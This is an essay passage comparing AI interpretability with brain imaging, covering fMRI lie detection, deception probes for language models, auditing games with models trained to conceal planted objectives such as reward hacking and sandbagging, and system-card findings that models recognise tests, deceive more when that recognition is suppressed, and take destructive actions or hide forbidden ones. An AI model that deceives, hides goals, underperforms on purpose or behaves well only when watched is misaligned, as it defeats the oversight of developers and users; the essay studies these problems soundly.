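Technical training does not seem to solve the problem. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists over-trusted the output of explanation tools, especially popular ones, and tended to take the charts at face value. According to the review, people who have spent a long time building a model may also more readily accept an explanation that fits their beliefs about it. The neuroscience experts in Weisberg's study did better,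 perhaps because they knew the subject of the irrelevant remark well, while an engineer who uses a chart every day may know much less about how the software draws it.

### An experiment with features and circuits

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether irrelevant interpretability detail makes a bad explanation of an AI system more convincing. Weisberg's design would be easy to adapt. Suppose that a chatbot gives the right answer to a sum and then abandons it when the user objects. The four explanations might be:

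| | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Without interpretability** | People who rated the chatbot's answers in training preferred agreement, so it learned to give way | The chatbot changes its answers more often when users object than when they don't |
| **With interpretability** | The same, plus "A sparse autoencoder shows that this happens because of feature 48,211, which is active during disagreements" | The same, plus the same sentence |

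Writers could realistically be tempted to add the extra sentence. According to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), a great many interpretability studies treat finding the components that affect a behaviour as a full explanation of it. But the detail would be relevant if the sentence added that the chatbot did not back down once researchers had turned the feature off. Specialists would therefore need to check every item to avoid the mistake that Farah and Hook found in the bar chart.

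The neuroscience experiments suggest several other precautions. The organisers should use many behaviours, since one example can be unrepresentative, and show each participant only one version of each. Some participants should see a filler sentence of the same length in place of the one about the feature. Others should see a colourful map of features, to test words and pictures separately. It would also be worth changing only the name of the method, telling some participants that "an MRI for AI" found the feature and others that "a statistical analysis" did.

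Participants should rate how satisfying the explanation is and how well they understand the chatbot, and then predict what it will do in a new conversation. If the feature raises both ratings without improving the predictions, it has given people a false sense of understanding. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 400 people in each of the two groups it compares. An effect of 0.09 would require more than 1,900 in each.

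A second part could test decisions, as Correll and colleagues did. Participants would look through the decisions of a hiring assistant that rejects every applicant over 50, and say whether they would let a company use it. Some would see only the decisions, while others would also see a display of labelled features, supposedly from the assistant but really from a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues have already shown that labels from such a network can score about as well as labels from a trained one. If the display made people more willing to approve the assistant, labels from an untrained network would have reassured them.

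## Can a scan tell whether a person or a model is lying?

People can tell a stranger's lies from truths only about 54% of the time, and police officers and magistrates do no better, according to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*. A machine that could reliably detect lies would be worth a lot of money, and two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, offered fMRI lie detection commercially. Amodei also lists lying among the problems that a brain scan for AI should find, and researchers have trained probes to detect it in language models. Lie detection is therefore the use of fMRI closest to what developers want from an "MRI for AI".

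### Lying on request

Researchers usually assume that the truth comes naturally, so a liar has to suppress it, and that this conflict shows up as extra brain activity. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, a 2024 review, describes this as a basic assumption of several kinds of lie detection.

In the simplest experiments, researchers tell people when to lie. In *Sex, Lies and fMRI*, each person answered 120 yes-or-no questions in the scanner, half personal and half about general knowledge. Two seconds before each question, they saw an instruction to lie or tell the truth. The researchers balanced lies and truths across topics and answers, so that a difference in brain activity would not simply reflect the topic or the answer.

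Other researchers used mock crimes. Steven Laken, the founder of Cephos, worked on experiments in which people "stole" a ring or a watch and then answered questions about it in the scanner. Participants usually earned a little money if their lie went undetected.

Most studies found more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when people lied or hid something. But *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* notes that even experiments with similar procedures did not fully replicate each other's results. The pattern also varied with the pretend crime. *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection* describes one study in which lying about a theft mainly activated the prefrontal cortex, and another in which lying about firing a gun activated the front of the cortex and a visual area.

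Those results are group averages, but a lie detector has to judge one person. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* reports that researchers often claimed accuracies of 90% or more for individuals too, but with willing and reasonably relaxed volunteers. Laken put the range at 86% to 97%, then conceded that accuracy was only 71% in a 2009 study of mock sabotage.

There were good reasons to expect accuracy to drop further outside the laboratory. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* points out that volunteers who lie on instruction never decide to deceive anyone and have little to lose. Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013), in *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, found that people's brain activity while lying about a mock theft depended on whether they believed a lie detector was switched on. Real suspects may also be ill, frightened or unwilling to cooperate.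 Nobody knows what share of them are lying, and without that base rate it is impossible to calculate how likely it is that someone who fails the test is lying.

People can also deceive without saying anything false. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, participants were free to lie or not, and a true statement counted as deception if the speaker expected the listener to disbelieve it. The researchers concluded that brain activity could reveal the intention to deceive. If so, the usual theory that liars suppress the truth seems unable to explain the result, since these speakers were telling the truth.

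### *United States v. Semrau*

Cephos held a patent on its method and advertised it as "unbiased and scientifically validated". In late 2009, the lawyer for Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, asked the company for help. Semrau ran two firms that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, and prosecutors accused him of billing health insurers for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had performed. He said the billing codes were confusing and he had acted in good faith. Laken agreed to test him and testify about the results without charge.

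Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* describes the test. Semrau answered questions about the charges, lying for half of each scan and telling the truth for the other half. Cephos compared activity in three brain regions between the two halves. If the regions were less active while he denied the accusations, Cephos would conclude that his denials were true.

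The first scan, about the billing codes, found him "not deceptive". The second, about separate charges for a medical test, found him deceptive. Laken blamed fatigue and scanned him again two weeks later with shorter questions, and he passed.

Laken discounted the failed scan because, he testified, the method had "a huge false positive problem" and made 60% to 70% of truthful people appear to be lying. In one study, only 6% of truthful people had passed. His report therefore described a failed test as only 6% accurate for someone who claims to be telling the truth. Peter Imrey, a statistician, testified that this was incorrect, and he was right. The 6% is the chance that a truthful person passes, not the chance that a person who fails is lying. Poldrack criticised the same confusion in reverse inference.

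In 2010 a magistrate judge, Tu Pham, recommended excluding the fMRI evidence, and the trial court did so. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud and acquitted him on nearly all the others. In September 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion. It noted that no U.S. jurisdiction had settled whether fMRI lie detection was admissible in a criminal case.

The legal test was fairly lenient. Federal judges once admitted a scientific method only if scientists in the field generally accepted it. According to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019), general acceptance is now one factor among several, along with testability, peer review and error rate. Pham thought that fMRI lie detection was testable and had been through some peer review. It failed on error rate and general acceptance, partly because researchers linked to Cephos had themselves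 written that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection".

The appeals court went further in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012). It doubted that anyone could measure an error rate for real lies, because only Semrau knew whether he had meant to commit fraud. Semrau was also 63, while the volunteers in Laken's studies were 18 to 50. The court found the third scan especially troubling, because a high rate of false positives could justify retesting anybody until they passed.

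The court had separate reasons to think the evidence would mislead a jury. The prosecution had not known about the test, so Semrau risked nothing by taking it. The result also covered all his answers together. Laken admitted that Semrau might have lied on some of the important questions, and could not estimate how many lies Semrau could have told and still passed. Stranch observed that a general finding of "not deceptive" was consistent with guilt on three counts out of dozens.

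Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the decision correct given what was known at the time. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* quotes a passage in which the court did not rule out accepting better technology. Little seems to have come of that, as the 2024 review still describes lie detection in interrogations as a "potential" use of fMRI.

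### How a deception probe works

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that probes for language models borrow heavily from fMRI decoding. It describes a probe that used a small Llama model's activations to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Detecting lies is harder because a model can also say something false by mistake, so researchers need examples in which the model presumably has the right answer but gives a wrong one.

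Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made the best-known attempt in 2025, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They tried several kinds of training data. One version works like this:

1. Take a list of simple facts, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun". Insert each fact as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest.
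2. Save the activations on the words of each fact, leaving out the last few.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The facts are identical in both sets, so it can use only the effect of the instruction.
4. To test a new reply, average the classifier's score over the words. Flag the reply if the average is above a threshold that only 1% of ordinary, harmless replies exceed.

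They tested their probes in situations where nobody had told the model to lie. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model plays a character with a reason to deceive someone.

The probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false alarms. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code had set the threshold from the scores of single words instead of whole replies. When they used whole replies, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in the role-playing test. That is still impressive for such a simple tool, though it missed about one in four. Goldowsky-Dill's team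 had warned that small choices could change the detection rate a great deal.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Like the fMRI volunteers, the models in the training examples lie because somebody told them to. AI researchers can at least measure how much this matters. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested a Llama model in scenarios that either instructed it to deceive or only gave it an incentive to. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 93% accurate on new spontaneous cases and 98% accurate on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed deception were 89% accurate on spontaneous cases.

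That is a modest loss, although the 89% is the best result from several combinations of where in the text the probe was trained and tested. The loss was much larger when the probe also had to identify the type of deception. After training on instructed deception, it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Luikham studied one model in scenarios written by another model, so the exact figures may not generalise.

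Cooney and colleagues tested whether methods that detect lies produced by a prompt also detect lies produced by training. They trained 13 models to have a secret. One kind treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine endings, but if the user asks, it says it doesn't know their gender. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of lies and honest replies classified correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing. Goldowsky-Dill's method fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models.

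Training may not have caused that drop. When the researchers produced the gender secret with a prompt instead, the same method still scored about 0.5, so it seems to detect this kind of lie poorly however the lie is produced. Their own probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted secret. Its score fell from 0.81 on ordinary prompted lies to 0.65 on the trained models, and training does seem to have caused that decline.

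Across 31 models, all the detectors tended to do better on prompted lies when the model was more capable overall.

### What else could the probe be detecting?

In the fMRI experiments, everyone who lied had been told to lie, so the researchers could not easily separate lying from following instructions. Deception probes have the same weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on answers from models told to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It reported each probe's AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer as more honest than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

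Most of the probes did well when the true answers came from the model's normal assistant character. But a probe could succeed there just by detecting the instruction to play a flat-earther, so the researchers put the true answers after the same instruction as the false ones. In another test, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is incorrect but in the right brackets.

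| Probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Square brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's instructed facts | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Cooney's "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| von Klinski's new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In these results for Llama 3.3 70B, a score of 0.17 means that the probe usually rated the wrong answer as more honest. It was apparently tracking obedience more than truth. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the tests.

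The new probe did better because its training data included cases where the instructions required a false answer. Von Klinski and colleagues designed that data to remove this confusion, so the probe's perfect score on the brackets is not very surprising, and they expect that other confusions remain. On another model, Cooney's probe was nearly perfect on the brackets and two similar tests but scored 0.17 on the characters with the same instruction.

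Lying may also have no single signal. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 90% accurate on misleading arguments from some models. They then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had used and trained another probe, finding from 20 directions in a small model to nearly 100 in larger ones. A probe that learns one of these directions from one kind of lie could easily miss another kind.

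### When is a model really deceiving anyone?

Researchers know who the thief is in a mock theft, but to tell whether a model is lying, they have to infer what it "believes". The makers of Liars' Bench, a widely used collection of model lies, do this by comparing a model's answers under different conditions. One kind of reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

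Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labels of a model's behavior as honest or deceptive are often doubtful. They worry most about strategic deception, like a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the opponent will think. An opossum that plays dead also misleads others, but by reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice could well be more like the opossum, and a detector that works on it might not detect strategic deception.

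Role-play makes the labels even less certain. In one popular test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and can hide a security breach from the president. Gemini replied with stage directions about its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, which suggests it was writing fiction and not trying to fool anybody. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the trading bot. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When they told Gemini it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise, so it may be wrong to call its answer a lie.

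Some labels may simply be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a model check a part of Liars' Bench in which models give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The checker disagreed with the official correct answer for 34% of the supposed lies, compared with 13% of the honest replies. The checker may have made some mistakes, but some of these "lies" were probably correct answers.

### Models with a known secret

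AI researchers can answer Stranch's objection that nobody can check a real lie, because they can plant the secret themselves. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) used two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them has it. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the text alone didn't reveal which model was lying, and their probe still separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

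Hollinsworth and colleagues improved their probes mainly by using more varied data. They trained them on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a false statement that the model should recognise as false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. They don't try to detect intent, which avoids some of the problems that Smith and colleagues raise. Seven of the eight secretive models they tested came from Cooney's project, where earlier probes had struggled. The AUROC was above 0.9 for five of the eight models and above 0.8 for two more. It was only 0.63 for the eighth, which deliberately underperforms in maths, but Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not "believe" in its goal until it sees an example of its own behaviour.

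These results are by far the best yet, and they weaken the case that deception probes cannot transfer to new kinds of lie. But on the secretive models, a simpler method did about as well without looking inside the model. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

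One of the models had its hidden goal only when it was dealing with business customers. When it denied the goal to other users, the probe flagged 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in those conversations the model, in a sense, believes its denial. Similarly, Laken conceded that his scans of people show only whether they believe what they are saying at the time.

Tests that rely on known secrets also tend to leave out the best-hidden lies, because researchers can be sure of a secret only if they can confirm it in some other way, as Cooney's group did by reading the models' reasoning. The group did not test its detectors against models trained to evade them, whose lies would probably be harder to detect.

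### False alarms

A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful detector. The probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for spotting AI agents that falsified something. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% at 1%. The transcripts came from Gemini, and the researchers replayed them through a different model to get activations, so the probe could detect signs of falsification in the text but not what Gemini had computed.

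Hollinsworth and colleagues also monitored agents that had secret instructions to do something the user had not asked for. Their best probes had an AUROC of 0.987, only slightly higher than the 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agents' actions. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, one of the probes detected suspicious steps by the largest Qwen model at a rate 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a monitor using Kimi K3, another large language model. In both studies, the AUROC does not show most of what a user would want to know.

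Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high, because it applies to each step. An honest agent that takes 100 steps would set off one alarm on average. On the longer tasks, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to keep false alarms down, which helps only if a developer knows what to ask. They acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in real use.

Developers are still in a far better position than Cephos was. In some studies, its method classified most truthful people as lying, and Laken could not scan thousands of honest billing executives to measure how often it would misclassify them. A developer can run a probe on millions of ordinary conversations before relying on it, and adjust the threshold if the probe flags too many of them.

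## What have internal examinations of AI models detected so far?

An auditing game, in which teams look for a fault that other researchers have planted in a model, can test whether interpretability works in practice. Anthropic staff ran one in early 2025. Amodei reported that more than one team found the fault, and that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues designed. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what its developers wanted. Marks's group trained the model to conceal this objective, because the game would be too easy if the model revealed it when asked. Three of the four teams found the objective, which is a real success, although with only four teams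 the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The result also doesn't show that the teams needed interpretability, only that some found it helpful.

In a later game, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. This failure is a good argument for trying to examine models' internals.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has already investigated a model knows the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI agents as investigators. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences, and had agents use it to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

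### Looking inside or asking better questions

Sheshadri and colleagues compared many tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one version for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include opposing AI regulation and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Some versions learned their behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described the model as behaving that way.

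The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with each version and, in most runs, use one extra tool. At the end it named ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each version and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
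| Chat, plus a second AI that gets the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that supplies the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without examining the model's internals. They help because a model that has learned to withhold information in its own replies may reveal it when it writes something else.

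The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions taught with documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on versions taught with conversations. Where the training against confession was stronger, investigators with internal tools did slightly worse than investigators who could only chat.

Results for some versions differed sharply from the averages. With chat alone, the investigator identified one of the versions that oppose AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features about AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. With an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14, and with two of the outside tools it reached 15. But this version was one of 12 that the researchers had also used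 while developing their tools, so the tools may work better on it than on other versions.

Some of the failures were the investigator's fault. One model cheats at programming by writing code that works only for the expected tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tool. Steering towards honesty had a worse problem, because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

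### Faults that nobody planted

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small, easily interpreted part of its activations. Faults from ordinary training could be spread more widely.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools for examining models' internals on unplanned behaviour, found by running models on large numbers of prompts, mostly from real users. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a piece of code. When an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it.

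In a prediction test based on experiments like this, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would substantially alter the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Agents with any of these tools predicted no better than agents without them.

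The result held for two target models and three families of predicting agent. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this brought no improvement. Three of the four researchers had worked on the natural language autoencoder, so they had little reason to want the tools to fail.

The tools affected the agents' answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Sometimes a tool revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised, and sometimes it misled the agent. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the concept that the edit targeted and the behaviour, without connecting them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

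This failure is narrower than it may sound. The researchers excluded steering and patching, interpretability's best methods for establishing causes, because an agent that could intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Developers also don't need a tool for this task, since they can edit the prompt and see what happens. Still, the result suggests that success in an auditing game may not carry over to ordinary faults.

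### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method on a practical task. The task was to detect harmful requests, even when they included a jailbreak, a trick meant to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some of the test requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

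They had expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar examples. A detector built from a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data than a probe that uses all the activations. The opposite happened:

- The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of example and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.
- A detector that used a single feature could not even fit its training data.
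- A detector with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.
- Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between its detectors and the probe.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information. A probe trained on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar examples than one trained on the activations themselves. The team also considered the possibility that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not have helped.

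The sparse autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the data. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests. The team removed this and similar clues before training its detectors, so the sparse autoencoder was partly responsible for the ordinary probe's success on new examples, even though the probe outperformed it.

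The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. It cautioned that one negative result proves little about other tasks, and cited a study by Anthropic researchers in which sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage at detecting biology-related misuse.

Other results were mostly similar. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried several tasks that seemed to favour sparse autoencoders, such as spotting poor-quality data, and found that simpler methods performed as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about that research, says the researchers "were initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true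 features in artificial data where those features were known.

These results count against sparse autoencoders more than against looking inside models, since the probe that outperformed them also uses activations. The DeepMind team thought such probes could already monitor for unsafe behaviour using little compute. But the probe detects harmful intent in the user's request, whereas the faults on Amodei's list are tendencies of the model itself.

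### Does the model recognise a test?

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's cards contain the most sustained attempt to use interpretability before releasing a model. Much of this work concerns whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. A model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but when it doesn't, researchers have to look for signs of suspicion in its activations.

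In the basic experiment, researchers find directions in the activations that are associated with the model recognising that it is being tested, then suppress those directions and rerun the safety tests. If the model behaves worse, its earlier results probably made it look safer than it is.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments of this kind in longer audits and in "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that this work influenced his team's change of direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic extended the method to tests of deception, flattery and biological knowledge, and estimated how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

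Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their natural language autoencoder in the audit of Opus 4.6. It found cases where the model apparently recognised a test without saying so, and it helped the auditors diagnose other safety problems. They used other methods, such as changing the prompt, to check the findings they published.

In April 2026, Anthropic suppressed the signs that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it was being tested, and the model's deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in other recent models. This was one of the issues that received the most attention inside the company during the assessment, and Anthropic disclosed it but still released the model.

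The increase is evidence that ordinary tests had underestimated the model's readiness to deceive, though it doesn't show by how much. Questioning alone might never have revealed this. Suppressing a direction can change more than its label suggests, as when subtracting the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common. If the directions for recognising a test overlap with general caution, suppressing them might cause misbehaviour that would not occur in a real setting. Suppressing unrelated directions of the same strength helps estimate how much of the increase is due to the disturbance alone, but it cannot rule out such overlap.

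Claude Mythos Preview, also from early 2026, went through a similar examination. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* calls the combination of internal analysis, measurement of test awareness and open discussion of its limits perhaps the most innovative part of the assessment.

The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 makes a bolder claim about what a model represents. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". If so, ignorance alone does not explain the behaviour, and a developer might choose a different remedy. But this is a reverse inference. A feature linked to wrongdoing might be active because the model is processing a description of a risky action, just as the "terrified" vector responded to a cheerful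 user's overdose. The finding also offers a possible explanation for misbehaviour that Anthropic had already observed without examining the model's internals.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team now also helps investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The aim is to find out what led the model to act as it did. This is closer to a post-mortem than to the checkup that Amodei described, though a good post-mortem can help prevent similar incidents.

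In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not to anything its researchers had found in the models' activations.

Research has not established how often models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated this for Opus 4.8 too. The review also points out that most of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model they were judging, so they may share its assumptions. It concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more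 confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

### What happened to the 2027 goal?

Amodei's target for 2027 was that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems". In February 2026, Anthropic set a more modest goal, to be met by 1 October 2026. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of the company's past goals, shows that it planned for interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" to its alignment assessments. A tool that revealed something new about a single fault could meet that standard.

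Anthropic was highly confident that it would achieve the other parts of this goal and moderately confident about the interpretability part. One reason was that, as it warned, interpretability work on a new model might not be finished when the model was ready for release, a serious drawback for a pre-release check.

Anthropic retired the goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) on 19 October while it reconsidered which alignment goals would be most effective. The update describes interpretability as an important part of alignment assessments and says that all recent system cards include evidence from it. Anthropic had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended.

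The update gives no measure of how much interpretability added to the behavioural tests. Anthropic was far more specific about another goal on the same roadmap, finding ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty. It compared its automated system with the best human entry on 24 combinations of question and filter, and reported that the system did better on 23 and tied on one. No similar comparison exists for interpretability, and none of the goals Anthropic listed in October is about it.

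*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems with measurable results. Lindsey, explaining a similar shift at Anthropic, argued that internal methods were increasingly needed because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitoring it by reading its text will probably miss more.

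Public evidence suggests that Anthropic is still a long way from reliably detecting most model problems. Internal methods have produced real findings, some of which would have been hard to obtain otherwise. But they have not yet been shown to consistently detect faults that nobody planted, and to do so early enough to affect a release.

### Would it pass as a medical test?

Before doctors rely on a new test, they want to know how it performs on people whose condition has been confirmed another way. They need its sensitivity, the share of ill people it correctly identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. They also want other teams to get similar results with other patients.

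Interpretability researchers have made the most progress on cases where the fault is already known. When they plant a fault in a model themselves, they can be surer of the right answer than many doctors are of a diagnosis. But the narrow training used to plant faults may make them unusually easy to see, and the methods may then look better than they are, just as a cancer test tried only on large tumours would. Recent incidents offer more realistic cases. Developers could give investigators a model from one of these incidents, without telling them what it did, and see whether they find the problem.

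The **sensitivity** measured so far is not reassuring. In AuditBench, even the best tool, which did not look inside the model, missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs. Some deception probes do much better on particular kinds of lie, and the DeepMind probe almost perfectly separated harmful from harmless requests, but none of these probes checks a model for problems in general.

Specificity is largely unmeasured for whole audits. All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an audit would find fault with a healthy model. The false confessions under honesty steering suggest that such false alarms are a practical problem. To measure their rate, researchers could include models without planted faults and allow the investigator to report that it found nothing. If it raised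 no false alarms on 59 such models, they could be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below 5%. They would still have to decide what counts as healthy, since ordinary models also have faults.

**Independent replication** is patchy. The two main negative studies of sparse autoencoders agree, but Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. Cooney's group had trouble reproducing the result of the best-known deception probe. The system-card findings are harder to check, because Claude's activations are not public. Anthropic has recently committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and giving them deeper access to its models than outsiders usually get. If that access includes activations, the evaluators could repeat the experiment on Opus 4.7.

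## How did neuroscientists respond to exaggerated brain-scan claims, and did it help?

A year before the 2008 US presidential election, the New York Times published an opinion article about the brains of 20 swing voters. Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues (2007), in *This Is Your Brain on Politics*, described scanning ten men and ten women who were looking at photographs and videos of the candidates. The voters also rated each candidate before and after the scan, but the most striking conclusions came from their brains:

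| What the voters saw | Active region | What the authors concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of Mitt Romney | Amygdala | Anxiety, which faded after voters saw his video |
| Photos of Hillary Clinton (voters who disliked her) | Anterior cingulate cortex | A struggle against unacknowledged impulses to like her |
| Photos of John Edwards (voters who rated him low) | Insula | Disgust or other strong negative feelings |
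| Photos of Fred Thompson | Superior temporal sulcus and inferior frontal cortex | Empathy |

When the scans and the questionnaires disagreed, Iacoboni and colleagues tended to trust the scans. The voters' answers showed no special connection to Thompson, but the researchers thought he might gain support because they saw signs of empathy in the voters' scans. Voters had rated Barack Obama fairly highly before the scan, but his photos produced less brain activity than anyone else's, so the researchers concluded that he had yet to make an impression on some of them.

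Three of the seven authors worked for FKF Applied Research, a company that sold fMRI marketing studies. Another, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, was at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The center announced in *Researchers peer into voters' brains* that the team had "got inside voters' brains".

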